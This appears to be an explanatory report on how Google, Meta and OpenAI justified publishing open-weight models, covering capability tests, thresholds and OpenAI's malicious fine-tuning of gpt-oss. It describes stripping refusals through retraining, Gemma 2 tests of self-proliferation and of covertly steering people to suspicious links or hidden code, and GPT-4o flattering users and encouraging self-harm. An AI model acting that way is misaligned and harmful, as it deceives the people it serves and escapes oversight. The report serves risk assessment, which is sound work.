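# How Google, Meta and OpenAI Justified Releasing Open-Weight Models: Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss

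## What must a developer justify before it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Google has published such models as Gemma since 2024, Meta as Llama and Muse, and OpenAI as gpt-oss. All three companies also keep other models on their own servers.

The companies defended their open releases in different ways. Google tested Gemma models that were weaker than its own best models. Meta asked whether a model would enable any of several predefined catastrophic outcomes. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might and checked how dangerous the result was. The strength of each argument depends on what a company hands over when it publishes weights and what it can no longer do afterwards.

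### Weights, source code and server access

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text to improve the predictions, and the trained weights encode the model's knowledge and abilities.

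Training a model is expensive, but the resulting weights are easy to copy. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two models, took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its 116.8 billion parameters fit in a 60.8 GiB file, small enough for a cheap memory stick.

Many recent models, including gpt-oss, use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some parts of the network run for each token, so developers quote both total and active parameters. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion in total and 5.1 billion active for each token. The active count mostly determines how much computing each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the machine needs. Anyone with a small company's budget can often afford the hardware. Google's developer guide puts the smallest Gemma 4 model at about 1.1 GB in its mobile form, which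 fits on a phone. gpt-oss-120b needs a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Even an 816-billion-parameter model can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

People often call such models "open source", but the term overstates what developers release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, also expects an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases its analysts checked came with such an account. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released its model's weights, data and training code together. When gpt-oss came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was keeping the training data and methods behind its most advanced models secret. Someone who downloads an open-weight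 model can change it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from.

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the work, including for profit. Other licences add conditions. But a licence restrains only people who worry about breaking it, and someone planning a cyberattack presumably does not, so licence terms can contribute very little to a safety argument.

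A company can instead keep the weights and run the model on its own servers, where users send text and receive answers. It can then check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model.

### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from a single site. A developer can ask hosting sites to take a model down, which makes it harder to find, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using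 and sharing the copies they already have.

Gemma's numbers are larger still. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reported over 400 million downloads and more than 100,000 modified versions by 2 April 2026. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that downloads had passed one billion by 20 August. Downloads far outnumber people, since one user or automated system may download the same file many times, but nobody could recall the copies already made.

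A developer also loses every safeguard outside the model. Companies commonly run filters on their servers to catch dangerous requests and answers. They can publish the same filters with the weights, and honest businesses will find them useful, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. OpenAI tells developers who build on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own protections to match those in its products. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model on their own machines. OpenAI says on its help pages that it does not receive what people send to copies of gpt-oss they run themselves. This privacy benefits a hospital that wants to keep patient records in-house, but it also benefits someone who wants to hide their requests.

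The remaining safeguards are inside the model. After the main training, developers train a model further to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so the refusals are included in the published file, but more training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that even retraining a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, and that people have already shared thousands of text models retrained specifically to drop their safeguards. They argue that someone with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at most make this laborious. Retraining takes much more memory than running a model, but a single person who manages it can share the altered copy with everyone else.

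Closed models have some of the same weakness. Several companies let customers retrain a model through a paid service, and researchers have broken safeguards that way. But the company can inspect what a customer is doing and end the service.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection, because retraining cannot bring back knowledge that the model never had, although someone who has the missing material could still teach it. OpenAI filtered text on hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. The evidence for filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced what a model knew about biological risks, and another in which a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking looks harder to filter than biology, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

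### Capability tests and refusal tests

Developers run two easily confused kinds of safety test. In a refusal test, the tester sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. A capability test, also called a dangerous capability evaluation, checks whether the model could do the harmful thing if it tried. A common example is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the model must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The tester can't measure the model's skill if it refuses, so a good capability test has to prevent refusals.

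Suppose one model could plan a serious cyberattack but refuses 99% of such requests, while a second refuses nothing but is very poor at hacking. The first may be acceptable on a company's servers, where filters and account bans back up its refusals. Once both models' weights are public, the first is clearly more dangerous, because its 99% refusal rate applies only to the version the developer shipped, and others can modify that version.

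Refusal tests are still somewhat useful after release. Most people who download a model will probably never retrain it, and many people use it through a hosting company. A model that refuses by default makes casual misuse less likely, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for a similar reason. But these tests are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, and the worst harms that developers worry about mostly involve such attackers.

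Capability tests can understate what a model can do, because the results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or training. An attacker with more patience or better software may get further, and after an open release attackers have years to try. They can also add skills that the original model lacked. OpenAI holds that a developer should therefore test a reasonable range of the changes a malicious person could make, including retraining. It did this for gpt-oss with a procedure it named malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

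### Thresholds

Large developers compare a model's capability scores with thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards. These risk thresholds are the levels at which the policy requires safeguards or forbids release. When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its thresholds include "High" and, above that, "Critical".

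OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its closed model Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This meant that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. The framework then required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model with them.

If a framework permits the release of a model above a threshold only with safeguards in place, an open-weight model cannot reliably meet that condition, because an attacker who downloads it can remove the safeguards. The developer has to show that the model stays below the threshold without them, even after any retraining an attacker could realistically afford. Alternatively, the developer can make a marginal risk argument, which is that releasing a model above the threshold would change little because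 similar models are already public.

The margin may be shrinking. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and Mozilla's more recent estimate is about four months. If the four-month lag also held for cyberattacks, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would exist in early 2027. The lag for cyberattacks could well differ, though, because the estimates are based on general benchmarks and software tasks.

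### What the developers hope to gain

The three companies weigh fairly similar benefits against these risks. Google stresses the freedom to modify Gemma and to run it privately, without a cloud service. OpenAI makes a similar point about health care in poorer countries, where cost and privacy often rule out a paid service. Meta argues that people should be free to run advanced models at home, and that open weights help safety research advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model is good evidence for the research benefit, because it let outside researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model without asking anyone's permission. Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

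### The releases

Licences have mostly become looser. The Decoder noted that earlier Gemma models had more restrictive terms written by Google, while Gemma 4, the most capable generation, is the first under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Meta making the same change with Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from (trained to imitate) its larger Muse model. Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark Open, which is far larger, returned to Meta's own licence, with limited commercial terms that let many developers use it free.

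Gemma 4 is still Google's current generation. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a fifth size in June. In December, Razzaq (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, also builds on Gemma 4. OpenAI has published only specialised open-weight models since gpt-oss. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presented versions of gpt-oss for sorting content under a safety policy, and the catalogue entry *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (LLM Reference, 2026) lists a tool for removing personal details from text. OpenAI's own list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes no open-weight model.

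In the table, B stands for billions of parameters. The E in two Gemma sizes stands for "effective", because the number excludes those models' large lookup tables.

| Release | Date | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Meta's Llama community licence |
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Google's Gemma terms |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B; 405B added in July 2024 (Llama 3.1) | Meta's Llama community licence |
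| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 9B, 27B; 2B added in July 2024 | Google's Gemma terms |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Google's Gemma terms |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109B and 400B total, each 17B active | Meta's Llama community licence |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 116.8B total, 5.1B active; 20.9B total, 3.6B active | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | E2B, E4B, 26B (4B active), 31B; 12B added in June 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
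| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30B | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816B total, 42B active | Muse Model License |

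## Why did Google judge Gemma safe to release?

Google builds Gemma from the research behind Gemini, its family of closed models, and each Gemma generation has been weaker than the best Gemini of its time. Much of Google's safety case follows from that gap, and Google presents the case in a technical report for each generation. The Gemma 2 report includes many test results for dangerous capabilities, but the report on Gemma 4, a far stronger model, includes none.

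### The argument

Google made its fullest case in the report on the first generation, the Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024). In it Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, admitted that the release was irreversible and that it could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) for malicious ends, even though its terms of use forbade this. Publishing the weights also meant giving up server-side filters. Google weighed these risks against the benefits to science, education, new companies and safety research. It expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" because people already had access to larger and more capable systems.

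Together with the later reports, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can undo the release, and some users will be malicious, so Google has to assess the risk beforehand.
2. Gemma is less capable than Gemini, and less capable than other models people can already get.
3. Tests on Gemma, or on a stronger model, find little dangerous capability.
4. The release therefore adds very little risk, and its benefits outweigh that risk.

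The comparisons with Gemini and with other public models support different conclusions. If Gemini is not dangerous, a weaker model probably isn't either. If a stronger model is already public, releasing a weaker one changes little, even if both are dangerous.

Google has also changed which systems it compares Gemma with when judging whether release is safe. At first, in 2024, it considered any larger system that people could use, including closed ones. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) consider only larger open models. That is a fairer comparison, because the owner of a closed model can ban people who abuse it. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not make this safety comparison, although its leaderboard places seven larger open models above Gemma 4 31B.

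Google published little evidence that Gemma 1 was safe. It reported scores on standard benchmarks for problems such as toxic language and social bias, and mentioned internal red teaming (having staff attack the model to find weaknesses). It acknowledged that the harms of open models were "not yet well defined" and that there was no established way to evaluate them. It said it might try longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access as models improved.

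### What the Gemma 2 tests found

Google tested Gemma 2 much more thoroughly. It ran the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, through tests its researchers had developed for frontier models. It published the results beside those of two Gemini models.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, easier hacking challenges solved | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
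| Google's own hacking challenges solved | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack the Box challenges solved | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation milestones reached | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Participants who felt a personal connection | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| Participants persuaded to click a suspicious link | 34% | 18% | 36% |
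| Participants persuaded to run hidden code | 11% | 14% | 17% |

Google tested Gemma 2's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges. The model solved many more of the easier challenges than CodeGemma, an earlier 7B programming model that had solved only 12, but it solved almost none of the harder ones. Google left out InterCode challenges that need internet access, so these scores are not comparable with those published elsewhere. In a separate test, Gemma 2 answered multiple-choice questions that required it to spot security flaws in code. It scored close to chance on three of the datasets and 72% on another, SecretPatch.

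Google tested whether Gemma 2 could self-proliferate, meaning copy itself to other machines and acquire the computing power to keep running. One task was to set up an open language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 reached about half of the intermediate milestones but finished none of the ten tasks, the easiest of which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. Google also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply for the model to finish all the tasks. The estimate was 12,462 bits for Gemma 2, compared with 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13,026 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

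The persuasion results were more mixed. Google recruited participants through Prolific, a research recruitment website. In one study, participants talked to the chatbot as if they were old friends catching up, and 75% said they would speak to Gemma 2 again, a higher share than for any of the Gemini models. In another, the chatbot posed as a learning assistant while secretly steering people towards a suspicious link or a piece of code. Many complied, which Google thought was partly because people trust a research platform. When the model tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £20 bonus to charity, they gave no more than people who had not talked to a chatbot. In a test of persuading people to believe a false answer, human persuaders shifted beliefs towards it by 23% on average, with a wide margin of error, while Gemma 2 had no measurable effect.

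The weakest published evidence concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and with a similar test by outside researchers on chemical hazards. It concluded that the models' knowledge was "low" but gave no scores, so readers can't tell how low it was or how Gemma compared with Gemini.

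I think the case that Gemma 2 was safe to release is fairly strong for hacking and self-proliferation, because the model failed completely on the hard tasks and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly failed them too.

The same table shows how quickly open models can catch up with closed ones. Gemma 2 beat the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the easier hacking challenges and on self-proliferation milestones, so the claim that Gemma was weaker than Gemini held only for the newer Gemini.

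### Why Gemma 3 got a narrower test

For Gemma 3, released in March 2025, Google dropped most of these tests. It adopted the heuristic that thorough testing of a stronger model often provides enough assurance about weaker ones. Google would run a streamlined set of evaluations and save in-depth work for models that might pose a heightened risk. It said this was partly to balance testing with development speed.

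Gemma 3 was weaker than Google's best model. The 27B version trailed Gemini 2.0 Pro on all ten benchmarks in the report's comparison. But Google did not name the more capable model whose testing was supposed to cover Gemma 3, or give that model's results.

Google made an exception for CBRN knowledge because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics. Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B. It scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 34.3%. Making CBRN weapons requires scientific skill, so the earlier "low" result might no longer have applied.

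*Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the same kinds of multiple-choice questions as before and reaches the same conclusion, that the model's knowledge was low, again without giving scores. Such questions test whether a model can recognise the right answer, but can't show whether it could help someone plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. A very low score would still be reassuring, since a model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to be much help with either task. The report has no new results for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

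### What Google published about Gemma 4

Gemma 4 was a much bigger improvement, probably in part because it had a thinking mode, in which it reasoned at length before answering. The scores below come from the July 2026 report.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal Bench Hard (tasks on a computer's command line) | 4% | 36% |

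Google decided to test Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when the model's score on GPQA Diamond had risen eight points. Gemma 4's score rose 42 points, and its programming improved just as sharply. By Google's earlier reasoning, Gemma 4 needed a new CBRN test and probably a new hacking test.

Google stated in its Gemma 4 report and in the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, that Gemma 4 underwent the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. But the only results it described concern content safety, meaning how often a model produces material such as hate speech, sexual content or encouragement of suicide. Google reported "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gave no figures. It may also have tested Gemma 4 for CBRN knowledge, hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion, but neither document contains results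 for these.

Google has disclosed more about Gemini than about Gemma. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate document about severe risks from a single closed model. The safety paragraph on Google's product page for Gemma 4 is about infrastructure security, which matters to a business worried about tampering but has little to do with what an attacker could make the model do.

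### Which version Google tested

Google publishes each Gemma model in a pre-trained version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which it has trained further to answer requests but avoid harmful ones. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google ran its safety tests on the instruction-tuned versions.

One reason to test the instruction-tuned models is that tuning can improve performance. It raised Gemma 2 27B's score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, from 62.6% to 67.4%, so the pre-trained version would not necessarily have shown more capability. But an instruction-tuned model may also refuse a dangerous task that it could do. The reports don't give the number of refusals in the capability tests, so a reader can't tell whether any of the failures were refusals. Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, but removing them doesn't remove the model's trained tendency to refuse.

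None of the four technical reports describes any adversarial fine-tuning. Google acknowledged in 2024 that attackers could retrain Gemma, but it has published no tests of what a model retrained this way could do. Its results therefore cover only the model as shipped, and the case for release assumes that retraining would not add much dangerous capability. This was plausible for Gemma 2, which was far from completing the hard tasks, but it is less obvious for a model as good at programming as Gemma 4.

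### Open weights in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google first published its safety framework in May 2024, three months after Gemma 1. The current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), came out about two weeks after Gemma 4's launch. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026).

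The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps attackers carry out high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Each CCL has a lower alert threshold. If a model crosses it, models may soon reach the CCL, perhaps before the next scheduled assessment.

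Google must assess a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It defines frontier models as ones whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". For models below the frontier, it "may" run a preliminary check to see whether they need the full assessment. Google can therefore skip the full assessment for a Gemma model that is clearly weaker than Gemini.

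Unlike the CCLs, this definition of a frontier model depends on how good Google's other models are. As Gemini improves, a Gemma model could reach a CCL while still being too far behind Gemini to count as a frontier model. Google would quite likely notice, since the framework includes a check for such cases, but that check is optional.

Under the framework, Google recommends protecting the weights of a model at the CBRN, cyber or manipulation CCL against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it can accept weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

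That exception covers only security. Before releasing a model that has reached a CCL, Google must also judge the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) acceptable and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced severe risks enough. This would be hard for an open model, because people can remove its safeguards. But Google can take into account that similar models with few safeguards are already public, so the framework does not completely forbid publishing the weights of a model that has reached a CCL.

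An internal governance body at Google makes these judgments. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed several of the changes but criticised Google for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

### Does "weaker than Gemini" mean safe?

Suppose dangerous capability in some area had a single score, and the threshold were 50. If Gemini scores 40 and Gemma is weaker, Gemma must be below 50, and Google doesn't need to test it. But if Gemini scores 90, a weaker Gemma could score 30 or 70, so Google has to test it directly.

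The inference also assumes that Gemma is weaker than Gemini in the area that matters, which general benchmarks don't guarantee. Attackers can retrain Gemma, whereas Google's tests of Gemini concern a model whose weights stay on its servers. For the inference to hold, Gemma has to be weaker than Gemini even after an attacker has retrained it.

If Gemini crosses an alert threshold but stays below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the inference still holds, but the argument is weaker because most of the safety margin is gone.

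A testing error would matter more for Gemma than for Gemini, because Google could not withdraw Gemma after releasing its weights. Google warns in the framework that others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing them.

On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A future Gemma model could be much weaker than Argon and still too dangerous to publish.

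### Google's best reply

Google could fairly answer that it never treated the heuristic as proof. It wrote that testing a stronger model "often" suffices, and it tested Gemma 3's weapons knowledge directly when the model's science scores rose. Alert thresholds are also designed to give early warning, so a model well below a Gemini model that reached one may still be far from having dangerous capabilities. And if the evaluations that Gemma 4 shared with Gemini included the framework's tests for CBRN and cyber risks, Google has direct evidence about Gemma 4 and doesn't need to infer its safety from Gemini's results. Google could add that larger open models were already available.

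This reply works well for Gemma 2 and reasonably well for Gemma 3, but for Gemma 4 it depends on results that Google has not published. The phrase "same rigorous safety evaluations" could cover dangerous capabilities, but in both the report and the model card it introduces a discussion of content safety, so it is at least as natural to read it as meaning content safety alone. Gemma 4 may well be below every CCL. Google could make that much easier to believe by publishing the model's hacking and CBRN scores, ideally including those of a version it had retrained to do as well as possible on those tests.

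## How did OpenAI test what an attacker could make of gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology and hacking, then measured the result. Google's reports on Gemma include no such test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method, called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The test used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with abilities similar to those of the released model.

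The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of the tests, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights. The evidence is much stronger for hacking than for biology, where the conclusion depends mostly on two tests of whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed.

### What "High" meant

OpenAI asked whether a capable adversary with the weights could train gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In general, a High model significantly amplifies existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could do without it. The definition specifies novices because experts need less help, and known threats because inventing a new pathogen is a different and harder problem.

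Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from skilled attackers using AI to remove bottlenecks and attack on a much larger scale. A model would need to automate real attacks to make this possible, which is much more than helping someone write code. In December 2025, according to TechInformed, OpenAI described a High model as one that could either develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

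In August 2025 OpenAI judged every existing model to be well below High for cybersecurity, but models were much closer to High in biology. On 17 July, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, and begun treating it as High in biology. It had rated o3 below High in both areas, and it compared the retrained model mainly with o3.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

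The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and has good software for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attacker also has a large computing budget, and Wallace and colleagues suggested seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

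Few people who might misuse a model have resources like these, though a government could have far more. The budget is also fairly large compared with the cost of the original training run, which would have been about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI did not say how much it spent on the retraining and left cost estimates for a follow-up.

Unlike almost any attacker, OpenAI could use the in-house training system behind its own reasoning models, such as o3. If OpenAI could not make gpt-oss much more capable with that system, a typical criminal group probably couldn't either, at least with the methods available at the time.

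### How OpenAI retrained the model

OpenAI used an extra round of reinforcement learning to stop gpt-oss from refusing unsafe requests, rewarding the model when it complied. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and after some mild tuning it kept its scores on general benchmarks. Removing the refusals was unsurprising, since others had already done the same to many open models.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models. The training data included public and internal biology questions, some of which OpenAI had built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In early experiments, gpt-oss trailed experts most at finding mistakes in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments, so OpenAI added training data for that task.

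To test the hacking risk, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model worked in an isolated computing environment with standard security tools and a web browser. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of the training set and used them for the final test.

A model that can browse can cheat, since people post solutions to these challenges online. OpenAI had o3 list the sites that held solutions or source code and then blocked them, along with any page that contained the hidden answer. It also blocked pages that named the challenge, unless the name was too generic. OpenAI saw no cheating in the hacking tests. In two of the biology tests, it blocked certain sites, ran a classifier over the browsing records and had people review what the classifier flagged.

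### Biology results

OpenAI's own biology tests covered four kinds of skill:

- The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that specialists rarely write down.
- The long-form questions ask for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which another AI model grades against a rubric.
- ProtocolQA has 108 questions about serious errors in published protocols. The model reads what went wrong in the laboratory and has to say how to fix the procedure.
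- TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, is similar but uses 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

The scores below are percentages. The models' scores come from an automated transcription of the charts in the paper by Wallace and colleagues, so they may contain small errors. The three Chinese open-weight models at the bottom had no browser and were not retrained.

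| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 80 (group), 63 (strong individual) | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss before retraining | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
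| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | about 75 to 77 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

The tacit knowledge score for o3 is a range because OpenAI's documents give different results. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, which is too small a gap to mean much, but OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best model on that test.

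Removing the refusals accounts for nearly all of the gain on the long-form questions. It raised the model's score from 0% to 62.5% without teaching it any new biology, because the model had been refusing questions it could already answer. On the other tests, where the questions are harmless and the model rarely refused, this step barely changed the score or slightly lowered it.

Browsing raised the model's score by 8.4 points on the tacit knowledge questions and by one to four points on the other tests. The biology training then added 4.6 points on the long-form questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and about one point or less on the other two tests. OpenAI also had the model answer the tacit knowledge questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve accuracy.

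So most of the extra danger came from the two cheapest steps, removing the model's refusals and connecting it to a browser. An attacker can even download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. Gathering specialist data and training the model on it was the expensive part of OpenAI's exercise, and it added much less danger.

The comparison with experts is less reassuring than the comparison with o3. The retrained model far exceeded the expert baseline on the long-form questions, and on tacit knowledge it beat the strong individual expert but not the group. It scored clearly below experts only on the two protocol tests, by 26 points on ProtocolQA (about 28 of the 108 questions) and by 11 points on TroubleshootingBench (five or six of the 52 questions). The TroubleshootingBench baseline came from only 12 scientists.

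These two tests are relevant because a novice trying to grow a pathogen would probably make mistakes, and a model that can't diagnose them would be much less useful. But OpenAI is inferring a lot from little evidence. Nobody in the study gave novices the retrained model and measured whether they got further in a laboratory, which is the criterion for High. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that OpenAI considers bottlenecks.

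SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more automated tests, covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and tasks for AI agents, and tried manually to draw out harmful help. Overall, it rated the retrained gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

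The training did not improve every relevant skill. In the same transcription of the charts, the fully retrained model scored 36.4% on SecureBio's virology questions, down from 42.2% when OpenAI had only removed its refusals. The drop might be noise, since the test had only 101 questions. Or OpenAI's training data may have suited some biology tasks better than others, in which case a different mix might have produced a stronger virology model.

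OpenAI also checked whether using less biology data in the original training had made gpt-oss safer. It had roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues found this partly reassuring, because if halving the data made little difference, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. They still listed restoring deliberately filtered documents as a way an attacker might make the model more capable, but did not try it.

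### Hacking results

For the capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI reported "pass@12", the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. On the professional challenges, OpenAI found that the retrained gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3. The retraining seems to have helped slightly, but the change was within the margin of error.

A harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan an attack and chain several steps. In one, it had to move between the machines behind an online shop by exploiting a series of flaws. OpenAI rated four ranges easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without help. OpenAI had no human scores, but it expected a security professional to solve all five.

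OpenAI's documents give conflicting results for the tests with hints. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any range even with them. Either way, the models were far from carrying out an attack on their own.

Removing refusals and training the model to browse had helped in biology but could do little for hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, dropped promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed.

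OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the scores. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions written by a predecessor of o3. It also had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

A real attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted the following curve to their results:

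$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

$p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt, $k$ is the number of attempts, and $\alpha$ reflects how similar the attempts are. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. With a 5% chance per attempt, 12 independent attempts have a 46% chance of at least one success. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the same 12 attempts are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success falls to 16%.

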